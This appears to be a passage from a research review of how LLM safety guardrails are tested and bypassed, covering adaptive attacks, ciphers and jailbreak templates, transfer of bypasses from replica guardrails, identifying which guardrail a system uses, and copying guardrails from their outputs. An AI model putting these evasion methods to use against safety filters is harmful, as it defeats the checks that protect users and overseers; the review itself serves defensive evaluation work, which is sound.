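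Fixed and adaptive tests can give very different results for the same guardrail. Suppose each of ten disguises gets a harmful prompt past a guardrail 10% of the time, independently of the others. A fixed test would measure a miss rate of 10%. An attacker who tried all ten on the same prompt would succeed about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even without learning anything from the failures.

### Fifteen guardrails and one set of altered prompts

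Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 published guardrail models and two versions of Mistral 7B, a general-purpose LLM, used as guardrails. Each model judged 100 blatantly harmful prompts from a public test set and 100 harmless ones, first as written and then after various alterations.

No guardrail flagged more than 3% of the unaltered harmless prompts, and 11 of the 15 missed 8% or less of the unaltered harmful ones. Harmful prompts were much harder to detect once altered, as the miss rates of three guardrails show. When an alteration had several versions, a prompt counts as missed if any version got through.

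| Alteration to harmful prompts | Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B (IBM) | ShieldGemma 9B (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 28% |
| Typing errors | 20% | 5% | 48% |
| Disguised keywords | 32% | 4% | 64% |
| Indirect wording | 32% | 6% | 49% |
| Ciphers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first column matters most in practice because Llama Guard 3 8B accounted for 56% of guardrail model downloads up to February 2025 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

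Granite Guardian looks far more robust than the other two, but it does much worse on harmless prompts. It flagged 10% to 27% of harmless prompts with typing errors, depending on the kind of error, and 92% of those with keywords disguised in one particular way. It had apparently learned to treat odd-looking text as harmful. A defender might accept false alarms on ciphers, which few honest users write in, but many honest users misspell words.

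Bassani and Sanchez also inserted the prompts into 84 jailbreak templates that people had shared online. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10% of the resulting harmful prompts on average, but each of the 100 requests got past it in at least one template. The same was true of nine of the 15 guardrails. MD-Judge, a guardrail from academic researchers, missed none of the harmful prompts, but it also flagged 89% of the harmless prompts in the same templates. It may have been reacting more to the template than to the request.

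In the study's best-known result, a gradient search with white-box access, fitted to each guardrail, got an average of 44.5% of harmful prompts past the guardrails by adding only one token. With four tokens, the average was 96%.

These are pass rates, since the study had no main model to answer the prompts. Bassani and Sanchez also didn't set the guardrails to a common false-positive rate, and 100 harmless prompts would have been too few to do so precisely. A guardrail that flags none of 100 could still have a true false-positive rate of almost 3% (at 95% confidence), many times the rates that Anthropic measured in production. Bassani and Sanchez say that their test can reveal weaknesses but can't establish that a guardrail is robust.

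### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Developers can train guardrails on the same public prompt collections that testers use, or on similar ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for signs of this by testing ten open guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new prompts.

Young reports that every guardrail did worse on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

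Some of these drops are misleading because accuracy counts both the harmful prompts a guardrail blocked and the harmless ones it allowed. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. Llama Guard 3 8B allowed most prompts, so harmless prompts accounted for much of its 51.1% accuracy on the public set but little of its 24.8% on the new one. Young's totals imply that it blocked about 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% of the harmful new ones, a small drop. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard gives about 91% and 30%, so the smaller share of harmless prompts in the new set doesn't explain its drop.

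The guardrails' false-positive rates also ranged from 0.6% to 35.9%, so a ranking by accuracy reflects both how well a guardrail tells harmful content from harmless content and how strict its settings are. Accuracy could depend on the instruction template that accompanied each prompt, too. Across seven templates, ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point.

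The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts, not 1,445, and it gives miss rates of both about 50% and 12.5% for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. Some of the new prompts also seem fairly harmless, such as those in which customers plead for exceptions to a shop's refund policy. A guardrail that screens for violence or weapons has no reason to block these, so part of the poor performance on new prompts may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful.

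Young also found that two guardrails answered the prompt instead of classifying it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of cases. Young regards this as a way for the guardrail itself to produce harmful content. But in most systems users never see the guardrail's output, so the more practical danger is that the system lets the prompt through when it can't read the verdict.

Young suggests that the guardrails may have been trained on the public prompts but accepts that the data can't prove it. The new prompts could instead have been harder or different in style.

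In a more direct check, Bassani and Sanchez took a published jailbreak that the Granite Guardian models almost always caught and reworded it while keeping its logic. The four Granite models missed at most 2% of harmful prompts in the original version, but between 29% and 98% in the reworded one. The models also flagged most harmless prompts in the original version, which suggests that they had learned its wording. However, the reworded version also worked better than the original against 10 of the other 11 guardrails, so it may simply have been a stronger attack.

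*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) gives cleaner evidence because the researchers trained the classifiers themselves and knew what the training data contained. One classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. On new prompts from the training datasets, its AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one) was 0.997. When the researchers withheld whole datasets from training and tested on those, the AUC fell to 0.912. The probe therefore ranked about 9% of pairs wrongly, up from 0.3%.

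The probe had not seen the test prompts in either case. It did better on familiar datasets because prompts from the same source share features, such as typical phrasing, that have little to do with whether they are malicious. A guardrail can therefore score too well on a public test set even if its developer trained it on none of those prompts. Withholding whole datasets from training corrects for this, but the withheld prompts are still fixed, and nobody wrote them to defeat that classifier.

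### Attacks fitted to twelve defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored an attack to each of twelve published defences. The team includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper is part of USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer-security conference.

Some of the twelve defences protect against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Others protect against *prompt injection*, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an AI system will read for its user, such as an email or a web page. An assistant that follows these instructions might send the user's private data to a stranger.

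The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. A model trained to ignore planted instructions followed them in 2% of cases in a fixed test and 96% in the adaptive one. The attack success rate against two defences that add markers or reminders to the prompt rose from as little as 1% to more than 95%. Nasr and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the defences, because they generally tested each defence with the test from its original paper.

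#### Results for the four filters

Four of the twelve were guardrail classifiers, or filters. Three (Protect AI Detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard) are small classifiers that their developers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is a proprietary service.

Nasr and colleagues tested the filters only against prompt injection. They used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent handles emails, calendars and similar tasks. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the planted instruction, so it had to get past the filter and also work on the main model. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model:

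| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |

The median leaves out cases where the search never succeeded. For Protect AI, the success rates also leave out some tasks that an attacker could not have completed because the filter misclassified the target data as an attack and removed it.

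PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of even the fixed attack. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack and resisted the adaptive search best, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Protect AI reduced task completion just as much but gave much less protection, so PIGuard's resistance can't come entirely from blocking more.

A fixed test can also make an unfiltered main model look safe. The fixed attack never succeeded against unfiltered GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. Adding PromptGuard did not change that rate, while PIGuard lowered it to 49% and Model Armor to 56%.

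Nasr and colleagues say that adding more filters does not solve the problem. They report getting past combinations of filters too, but give no success rates for these. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

It is unclear how far these results apply to the guardrails that large AI companies use against dangerous chemistry questions. PromptGuard has 86 million parameters, while the models in Bassani and Sanchez's test have between 1.5 and 9 billion. Injection filters may also have to catch ordinary requests that are harmful only because the user didn't make them, whereas a request for help making a nerve agent is harmful whoever makes it.

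#### Automated search and human testers

An automated search produced the adaptive results in the table. The researchers also ran a competition, with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to get planted instructions past several of the defences. Participants beat every challenge, including those with filters.

Nasr and colleagues had results from both human attackers and the search for 29 combinations of task, defence and main model. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries per combination. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could attempt a challenge and only one had to succeed, whereas the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

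A skilled person and the automated search were about equally effective, and a large group of people was more effective than either. Nasr and colleagues think the search would improve considerably with several independent runs, since its results varied a lot between runs.

The competition also shows why the share of successful submissions is a poor measure of security. For five of the six main models, that share was higher with PromptGuard than without it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter that only blocks text is very unlikely to have made attacks easier. More likely, the people who attempted the two versions differed in skill or effort, or had already learned what worked. Whether anyone succeeded, and after how many attempts, is a more informative measure.

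### What makes an adaptive test sound

Testing a defence with an attack designed for it is not enough to show that the defence is robust. The developers of the thirteen defeated defences in NIST's example had already tried their own adaptive attacks, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues. Developers have little incentive to break their own work, and a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. Nasr and colleagues therefore ask developers to make it easy for others to run attacks against their defences.

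A report of an adaptive test should first specify what the attacker could see and how much they knew about the defence, because success rates can be misleading without that information. In the filter tests, the search received each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. Against MELON, a defence that runs the main model a second time as a check, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

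The query budget makes just as much difference. Half of the successful searches against Model Armor needed 22 queries or fewer, so a test that stopped at 22 would have reported a success rate of about 45% instead of 90%. Plotting the success rate against the number of queries avoids this problem, because readers can look up the rate for however many queries they think a real attacker could make. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, well short of the 800-query limit, which suggests that a tester with queries left should start a new search instead of continuing the same one.

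Testers also need to set the guardrail's threshold at a false-positive rate that an operator would accept. None of the three large studies here did this. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the filters' slight resistance might disappear if someone tuned them to block fewer harmless requests. To show that a guardrail flags less than 0.1% of harmless traffic, testers need to run about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm. Those prompts should resemble real traffic, including its spelling mistakes, because the Granite Guardian results show how much a guardrail's false-positive rate can depend on whether the text is clean.

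A test also needs a judge to decide whether each attack succeeded. If the judge is itself a model, the search may find inputs that fool the judge instead of the defence. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, an automated attacker learned to raise its score through repetition that was little evidence of whether the defence worked, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. AgentDojo reduces the problem by checking whether the agent took a particular action, such as sending an email, but this automatic check sometimes failed and people had to settle disputes. Judging a written answer about chemistry is harder, and a judge from the same model family as the guardrail may share the guardrail's blind spots.

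Finally, an attack succeeds only if the attacker gets a useful answer from the model. In Bassani and Sanchez's study, 12 of the 15 guardrails missed every harmful prompt when the attacker could choose among ciphers. That 100% pass rate is only an upper limit on the attack success rate. A sound test of a jailbreak has to run the whole system and compare its answer with an unguarded model's, as Anthropic's tests did.

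Even in a test that meets all these conditions, a failed attack shows only that these attackers did not find a weakness with this budget, whereas a single successful attack proves that one exists.

### How realistic the attackers are

An operator could object that these tests assume an unrealistic attacker. Real services rarely reveal a filter's confidence score, and few criminals have the computing power of a leading AI company. On this view, a 90% success rate in the laboratory is weak evidence about the risk to a deployed system.

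Nasr and colleagues reply that they are asking whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources, so that a good result reflects the strength of the defence and not the attacker's ignorance. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption takes more computation than anyone can perform, whereas a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours offers no comparable protection. They leave how efficiently such attacks could be run to later work.

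This is a good answer to a developer who claims that a filter is robust. It is less helpful to an operator who wants to know whether the filter will make most attackers give up, because that depends on how much effort an attack takes, which Nasr and colleagues chose not to study.

In their tests, the median successful search needed only between 21 and 46 queries to get past a filter in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human participants beat every challenge without seeing the filters' scores or knowing which defences were in place, so unrealistic access to scores can't explain all of the successes.

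The participants did have other advantages. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded, which someone who plants an instruction in a stranger's email normally can't do. Attackers in both the search and the competition could also keep trying after repeated failures against the same target. An operator who bans accounts might stop them long before the 46th attempt, unless the attackers had practised on a replica.

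## Experiments that carry a bypass from a replica to the real guardrail

An attacker who practises on a replica can fail thousands of times without the defender noticing. The defender needs to know how often an input that gets past the replica also gets past the real guardrail. The few studies that have measured this for guardrails report success rates from under 1% to 73%, but the replica contributed little to the highest rates. Most other experiments on transfer tested image classifiers or main models, whose refusals come from their own training rather than from a separate classifier.

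### Transfer between guardrails

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the most complete test in *STACK* (2025, revised 2026). They built a guarded chatbot from open models, with Alibaba's Qwen3-14B as the main model. Google's Gemma 2, given a written instruction and a few examples, served as the guardrail and checked both the question and the finished answer. The test questions came from ClearHarm, a collection of requests about weapons that have no innocent use. The attacker had up to 40 attempts at each question, and an attempt succeeded only if a judge model gave the answer full marks for being both specific and convincing.

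The best existing attack, without adaptation to this guardrail, succeeded on none of the questions. An attack developed on a replica succeeded on 33%, and one developed with feedback from the target succeeded on 71%. The replica's classifiers used Qwen3, a different base model from the target's, and a much simpler instruction. Both the replica and the target used general-purpose LLMs that were instructed to do the same task but not specially trained for it.

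McKenzie and colleagues set the thresholds so that the guardrail refused 15% of a set of harmless queries, a rate they call impractically high for most applications. Some of those queries were of a kind that models often refuse by mistake, so the guardrail would probably refuse less than 15% of ordinary traffic. Even so, the setting favours the defender, because a guardrail with a more practical threshold would probably have let more attacks through.

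In other ways the test favoured the attacker. The researchers ran the search on the replica ten times and, to save time, chose the best candidates by checking them against the target's individual classifiers. The 33% is therefore the result for an attacker who had already queried the target before the attack. A real attacker often can't query the classifiers separately. McKenzie and colleagues say such an attacker could test candidates on the whole system instead, but this would presumably take more queries and give the defender more chances to notice.

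The guardrail also checked only complete answers, whereas Anthropic's classifiers check an answer while the main model is still writing it. McKenzie and colleagues expected their transferred attack to fail against classifiers that work this way, and they could not transfer the kind of attack that would be needed.

More effort on the replica might have closed some of the gap between 33% and 71%, so the gap may overstate how much feedback helped. The attack with feedback took 507 hours on a high-end graphics processor and cost about $1,000, while the transferred attack took 15 hours and cost about $30. Neither figure includes the cost of earlier trials.

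Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested whether an open guardrail could help an attacker bypass a commercial one. They ran eight established methods of altering text against Azure Prompt Shield, a Microsoft service that returns a verdict without a score. They first used only the service's verdicts, then added guidance from the scores of Protect AI v2, an open guardrail. The best success rate rose from 15% to 19% on 78 jailbreaks and from 70% to 73% on 476 prompt injections.

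Most of that 73% did not depend on the replica. Prompt Shield missed 41% of the unaltered injections, and alterations made without the replica raised this to as much as 70%. The replica helped some methods by more than the difference between 70% and 73%. On injections, five of the eight methods gained about eight to ten percentage points, two gained less, and one became slightly worse.

Hackett and colleagues assumed that the attacker could query Prompt Shield without limit, so the attacker used the replica in addition to querying the target. They measured only whether Prompt Shield missed the prompt, so these figures are pass rates. They acknowledge that their alterations may have made some prompts less effective against the main model.

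*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reports the clearest failure of transfer between guardrails. The researchers altered safe images so that guardrails would flag them as unsafe, which a company might do to disrupt a competitor's service. Images altered using white-box access to one of four image-reading guardrails succeeded against that guardrail 75.6% to 85.9% of the time, but against the other three only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time.

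This attacker would not want to disrupt their own guardrail, so low transfer suited them, and the result doesn't show how well images designed to transfer would have worked. The result also concerns false alarms, whereas an attacker seeking dangerous information needs the guardrail to miss harmful content. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* attributes the low transfer to the guardrails' different vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers. That is plausible, but testing it would require two guardrails with the same encoder.

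### Transfer between main models

The best-known negative results come from attacks on main models. A *trigger* is a string of tokens that makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. After Zou and colleagues found that some of their triggers also worked on commercial models, many people concluded that such triggers were universal.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested that belief on 13 open models. They produced three triggers from each of three combinations of source models that had worked for Zou and colleagues. They then measured how much each trigger increased the share of 25 harmful requests that a model answered. They had used the same requests to develop the triggers, which should have made success easier.

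Some triggers transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average increase was zero against Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. The developers of those last three models had used preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the answers that human or AI judges prefer. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to attack.

Triggers developed on Llama 2 7B also failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa, although the two models belong to the same family. This is weak evidence against transfer, because the triggers that Meade and colleagues developed directly on the 13B model raised the success rate on that model by only four percentage points on average.

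Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They conclude that the method does not reliably find triggers that work across models, but they don't claim that such triggers cannot exist. They later gave the paper a more cautious title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) also found poor transfer when it tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models that read both images and text. The images worked on the models used to develop them but rarely on others. Partial transfer occurred only between nearly identical models, such as versions of one model from different stages of its training. Transfer to a particular target improved when the researchers developed the image on a larger group of models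 that closely resembled the target.

Both studies tested models that developers have long since replaced, and later work only partly supports their findings. The 2025 comparison of 20 open models found that jailbreaks did transfer between many pairs. The low rates in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* suggest that image attacks still transferred poorly in 2026, at least between those four guardrails.

Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Alignment*, treated a main model's decision to refuse as a classifier inside the model and used parts of the model as replicas of that classifier. Attacks developed on half of Llama 2 succeeded against the whole model 70% of the time, compared with 22% for attacks developed on the whole model. Demontis and colleagues had noted that attacks developed on a replica can succeed more often than attacks developed on the target if the replica is easier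 to search.

An attacker needs the target's weights to use part of the target as a replica, so this result does not apply to attacks on closed services. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues counted any refusal that turned into compliance as a success, a much looser standard than the maximum score that McKenzie and colleagues required.

None of the experiments on main models can establish a transfer rate for guardrails. Bypasses might transfer between guardrails even when jailbreaks do not transfer between main models, because a bypass only has to move the guardrail's score past a threshold.

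### The results side by side

These rates use different definitions of success, so they can't rank the attacks or the defences.

| Study | Source | Target | Kinship | Access to the target | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Qwen3 classifiers | Gemma 2 classifiers guarding Qwen3-14B | Different base model, same task | Checks on its classifiers to choose candidates | ClearHarm questions, up to 40 attempts each | 33% |
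| Hackett and colleagues | Protect AI v2 | Azure Prompt Shield | Different developers, partly shared task | Unlimited verdicts | 78 jailbreaks | 19% at best (15% without the replica) |
| Hackett and colleagues | Protect AI v2 | Azure Prompt Shield | Different developers, same task | Unlimited verdicts | 476 injections | 73% at best (70% without the replica) |
| *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* | Each of four image guardrails | The other three | Same task, different vision encoders | None during development | 12 source–target pairs | 0.7% to 3.7% |
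| Meade and colleagues | Vicuna and Guanaco models | Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B, Starling 7B | Different main models | None during development | 25 requests, nine triggers | No average increase |
| Meade and colleagues | Llama 2 7B or 13B | The other of the two | Same family of main models | None during development | 25 requests, three triggers per source | No reliable transfer |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Open image-and-text models | Other such models | Mostly different main models | None during development | More than 40 models | Little or none, except between near-copies |
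| Noirot Ferrand and colleagues | Half of Llama 2 | All of Llama 2 | Part of the target | Weights | Harmful requests that the model should refuse | 70% (22% when attacking all of it) |

### How to read a transfer rate

If a tester tries 50 inputs from a replica on a guardrail and none gets through, the true success rate could still be about 6%. At that rate, the chance of 50 failures in a row is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. When every trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence. The limit is 6% after 50 failures and 1% after 300.

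This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Meade and colleagues tried nine triggers on 25 requests, or 225 trials against each model. If all of them failed and were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 1.3%. But a trigger that fails on one request will probably fail on similar ones, so it may be more accurate to count nine trials, one per trigger. Nine failures out of nine are compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%. The higher limit matters more to a defender, because an attacker can produce many triggers and needs only one that works.

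Small samples can also make a replica look more useful than it is. Hackett and colleagues report that guidance from the replica improved one method's success on jailbreaks by 33%, but this was a rise from 9 to 12 successful prompts out of 78. Even if only three prompts changed, all in the attacker's favour, that could easily be luck, since three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four. The gains of eight to ten percentage points on 476 injections are much less likely to be luck.

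How often the guardrail missed prompts before the attack also matters. Hackett and colleagues counted every altered prompt that Prompt Shield missed, including those it would have missed anyway. Meade and colleagues reported how much a trigger raised the success rate. Measured as an increase, Hackett and colleagues' best result on injections is 32 percentage points rather than 73%, and their best result without the replica is 29 points rather than 70%.

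#### Choosing the best candidate

Researchers usually develop several attacks and report the best one, which inflates the result. Suppose ten attacks each have a true success rate of 20% and a tester tries each on 50 questions. By luck alone, the best of the ten will score about 29% on average. The tester can remove this inflation by retesting the best attack on new questions.

The 71% that McKenzie and colleagues reported was the best result from four attacks they ran on the full system, and the 33% also depended on choosing good candidates. Some of the advantage of choosing is real, since attacks differ in quality and a real attacker would choose too. But the attacker has to query the target to find the best candidate, and those queries should count toward the access the attack required.

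The choice of replica can mislead in a similar way. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) examined the common practice of testing transfer between image classifiers by comparing attack methods using a single standard replica. A different replica could also produce high success rates under the same lenient test. A high rate may therefore reflect a lucky match between replica and target rather than a method that transfers well in general.

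#### Counting attempts

A success rate per question can be much higher than the rate per attempt. The McKenzie test counted a question as a success if any of up to 40 attempts worked. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 33% per question would imply a chance of about 1% per attempt. The attacker would then fail about 99 times for each success, giving an operator who logs blocked requests many chances to notice the attack. But some questions were probably much easier than others, so successes may have come quickly on those and not at all on the rest.

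A low transfer rate may offer little protection if an attacker can try many candidate bypasses, although candidates from the same replica tend to fail for the same reasons. The protection comes mainly from limiting the number of attempts.

### Which replicas are close enough

The evidence for transfer is strongest when the replica is nearly identical to the target. Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer only between near-copies, and Noirot Ferrand and colleagues had high success with replicas taken from the target itself. *NetGuise* (2026) studied how to disguise internet traffic from the classifiers that censors use. Its disguises succeeded 89.2% to 93.9% of the time against the exact classifier used to develop them. Against separately trained classifiers of the same design, the rate was 5.8 to 14.4 percentage points lower. The drop may differ for text guardrails, but the result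 shows that an attack can lose little effectiveness when the replica has the target's design but different weights.

Attackers have little trouble transferring a bypass when a defender deploys a published guardrail unchanged. It is harder to tell how much protection a defender gains by changing the base model, the training data or the task.

#### Shared base model

An attack can transfer even when the replica and the real guardrail have different base models. McKenzie and colleagues succeeded on a third of their questions with a replica built on another company's model. It is less certain whether a shared base model makes transfer more likely. The 2025 comparison of 20 main models supports the idea indirectly, because it linked transfer to similar internal representations, which models with a common base probably share. The failed transfer between the two Llama 2 models is only weak evidence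 against it, because the triggers worked so poorly to begin with.

For guardrails, the idea is still a reasonable conjecture. None of these studies tested the same attack on two guardrails that differed only in their base model. The McKenzie replica and target also had different instructions, and the four image guardrails may have differed in much more than their vision encoders.

#### Shared training data

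There is even less evidence on the role of training data. Zou and colleagues suggested that their triggers worked well on ChatGPT because Vicuna, one of their source models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers, but they did not compare Vicuna with an otherwise identical model trained on other data. In the digit experiments by Demontis and colleagues, attacks transferred between classifiers trained on separate sets of images, so the replica needed training data similar to the target's, but not the same images.

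McKenzie and colleagues suggest that developers could hinder transfer by training guardrails on private data, but they did not test this. Their target had no special training as a guardrail, so the experiment can't show how such training would have affected transfer.

An attacker can also approximate the effect of the training data by training a copy on a guardrail's verdicts. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports that such copies predict a commercial guardrail's behaviour well, even on a type of attack missing from their training. For ChatGPT, a copy trained on jailbreaks and tested on injections distinguished the blocked prompt from the allowed one in 96% of pairs. A copy trained on injections and tested on jailbreaks did so in 88%. These figures don't measure how often a bypass developed on the copy works on the original. Two classifiers can agree on nearly all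 existing prompts and still have poorly aligned gradients, in which case they would respond differently to a newly disguised prompt.

#### Similar task

Attacks almost never transferred between the four image guardrails, even though all four screened for unsafe content, so a shared task is not enough for transfer. It may still help. In the experiment by Hackett and colleagues, guidance from Protect AI v2 raised success on injections by about six percentage points on average across the eight methods, but success on jailbreaks by less than two. Protect AI v2's developers trained it to detect injections and say they did not train it to detect jailbreaks.

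That pattern is consistent with a shared task making a better replica, but there are other possible explanations. The jailbreak prompts were longer and more complex, which Hackett and colleagues think makes changes to single words less effective. With only 78 jailbreaks, the smaller gain could also be partly due to chance.

#### Robustness and size of the replica

Experiments on other kinds of classifier have also compared replicas, and their results seem to conflict. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models made better replicas on average, while in *NetGuise* the larger of two replicas produced attacks that transferred more reliably. The findings may be compatible, because a carefully trained larger model doesn't necessarily fit more quirks of its training data.

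*Defense That Attacks* (2025) measured transfer between image classifiers, averaging each result over 2,000 images and 32 replica-target pairs. Attacks transferred better if the replica had been trained to resist adversarial examples, especially if the target had too. If this holds for guardrails, a developer who publishes a more robust guardrail also gives attackers a better replica. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), however, found no correlation between a replica's robustness and how well attacks transferred from it.

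The second result is less of a contradiction than it seems. It comes from ten image classifiers, each with some defence, and the correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so there could still be a moderate relationship. This part of the study also compared defended replicas only with each other, not with undefended ones.

#### A test that would separate the conditions

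A developer could find out which conditions affect transfer by training several guardrails that differ in one respect at a time. For example, one pair could differ only in training data and another only in base model. The developer would set them all to the same false-positive rate, develop attacks on each one, and test those attacks on the others using new requests. Distinguishing a 10% transfer rate from a 20% rate would take about 200 independent requests for each comparison. The developer would also need to repeat the attack search several times on each guardrail, because testing a single attack on 200 requests gives little information about how well another attack would transfer.

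## Studies of what an outsider can learn about a guardrail

A replica is most useful when it closely resembles the target, so an attacker benefits from learning about the target first. An outsider might find out which guardrail a system uses, which component blocked a request, or how the guardrail scores text. Learning one of these doesn't necessarily reveal the others. For example, an operator may disclose that it uses Llama Guard but return refusals that don't show whether Llama Guard blocked the request or the main model refused it.

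### Which guardrail a system uses

An attacker who learns the name of a guardrail with public weights can download them and gain white-box access. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that, with only black-box access, they could tell without error whether each of four open guardrails was present in AI agents they had built for the test.

Yang and colleagues built 11 agents on each of two main models, one with no guardrail and ten with different guardrails, and later tested 36 combinations of input and output guardrails. The results show that the four guardrails behave differently enough for an outsider to tell them apart, but not that identification would work on a commercial service that limits queries or adds its own filters. Yang and colleagues did not try to identify rule-based filters, and they left fully proprietary guardrails, which they describe as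 harder to identify, to future work.

Their results for modified guardrails may matter more to operators. Two guardrails called Aegis, both fine-tuned from Llama Guard, still matched it when they screened an agent's input. They scored 1.00 and 0.81, where anything above 0.5 counted as a match. Operators therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a public guardrail hides its origin. A guardrail's owner could also use identification legitimately, to check whether someone else is using the guardrail without permission.

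### Which component blocked a request

An attacker who knows whether the input guardrail, the main model or the output guardrail stopped a request can work on one obstacle at a time. Similarly, a thief opening a lock with three ten-digit dials may have to try all 1,000 combinations if the only feedback is whether the lock has opened, but would need at most 30 tries if each dial clicked at the right digit.

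The stages of a real system are not fully independent. McKenzie and colleagues found that changes that helped a request get past the classifiers sometimes made the main model's answer less useful. Knowing which stage had blocked a request still helped them, and the attack that used this feedback succeeded more than twice as often as the one they developed on a replica.

McKenzie and colleagues also report that the API for Claude Opus 4 showed which component had blocked a request, and that an outsider could infer this for GPT-5 from its behaviour over successive requests. Newer models have replaced both, and the developers may have closed these leaks.

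### How the guardrail decides

Model extraction is easiest to follow with a very small spam filter. Suppose it counts the words "prize" and "agenda" and calculates

score = w₁ × (uses of "prize") + w₂ × (uses of "agenda") + b

An outsider knows the formula but not the numbers w₁, w₂ and b. They send an empty email, which scores −1, so b is −1. An email containing only the word "prize" scores 1, so w₁ is 2. An email containing only "agenda" scores −2, so w₂ is −1. After three queries, the outsider has an exact copy of the filter.

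A linear filter with d features has d + 1 unknown numbers, so an outsider can recover them with d + 1 queries if each query adds new information. A filter with 1,000 features would take 1,001 queries. Passing the result through the logistic function doesn't protect the filter, because the outsider can reverse that step.

If the filter returns only "spam" or "not spam", the outsider has to search for the points where the verdict changes. Each query can halve the range containing such a point, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. The outsider therefore needs roughly ten queries for each number instead of one. They can't recover the exact scores, because doubling w₁, w₂ and b would leave every verdict the same, but they don't need the exact scores if they only want to get past the filter.

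In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) compared copying a model from its verdicts alone with copying it from exact scores, using the small models of the time. Copying a linear classifier from verdicts alone took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with exact scores. An approximate copy that agreed with the original on more than 99% of tested inputs took 827 queries. They also used exact scores to copy a digit classifier they had trained on Amazon's service. This took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents.

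The neural networks that Tramèr and colleagues copied had only about 1,000 parameters, yet a close copy took an average of 108,200 queries when the service returned only verdicts. At the same ratio of about 100 queries per parameter, a guardrail with 8 billion parameters would need 800 billion. But an attacker can start with a public LLM, which can already process language and only has to learn which text the guardrail flags. The copy can also be fairly rough. Tramèr and colleagues cite work from the same year in which attacks transferred from copies that agreed with the target about 80% of the time.

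The d + 1 result would apply to a linear probe only if the outsider could calculate the main model's activations. Revealing a probe's scores is therefore especially risky when the main model has open weights.

#### Copies of commercial guardrails

*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* reports that outsiders with only black-box access to ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 spent less than $85 on query fees to train models that imitated much of these systems' safety behaviour.

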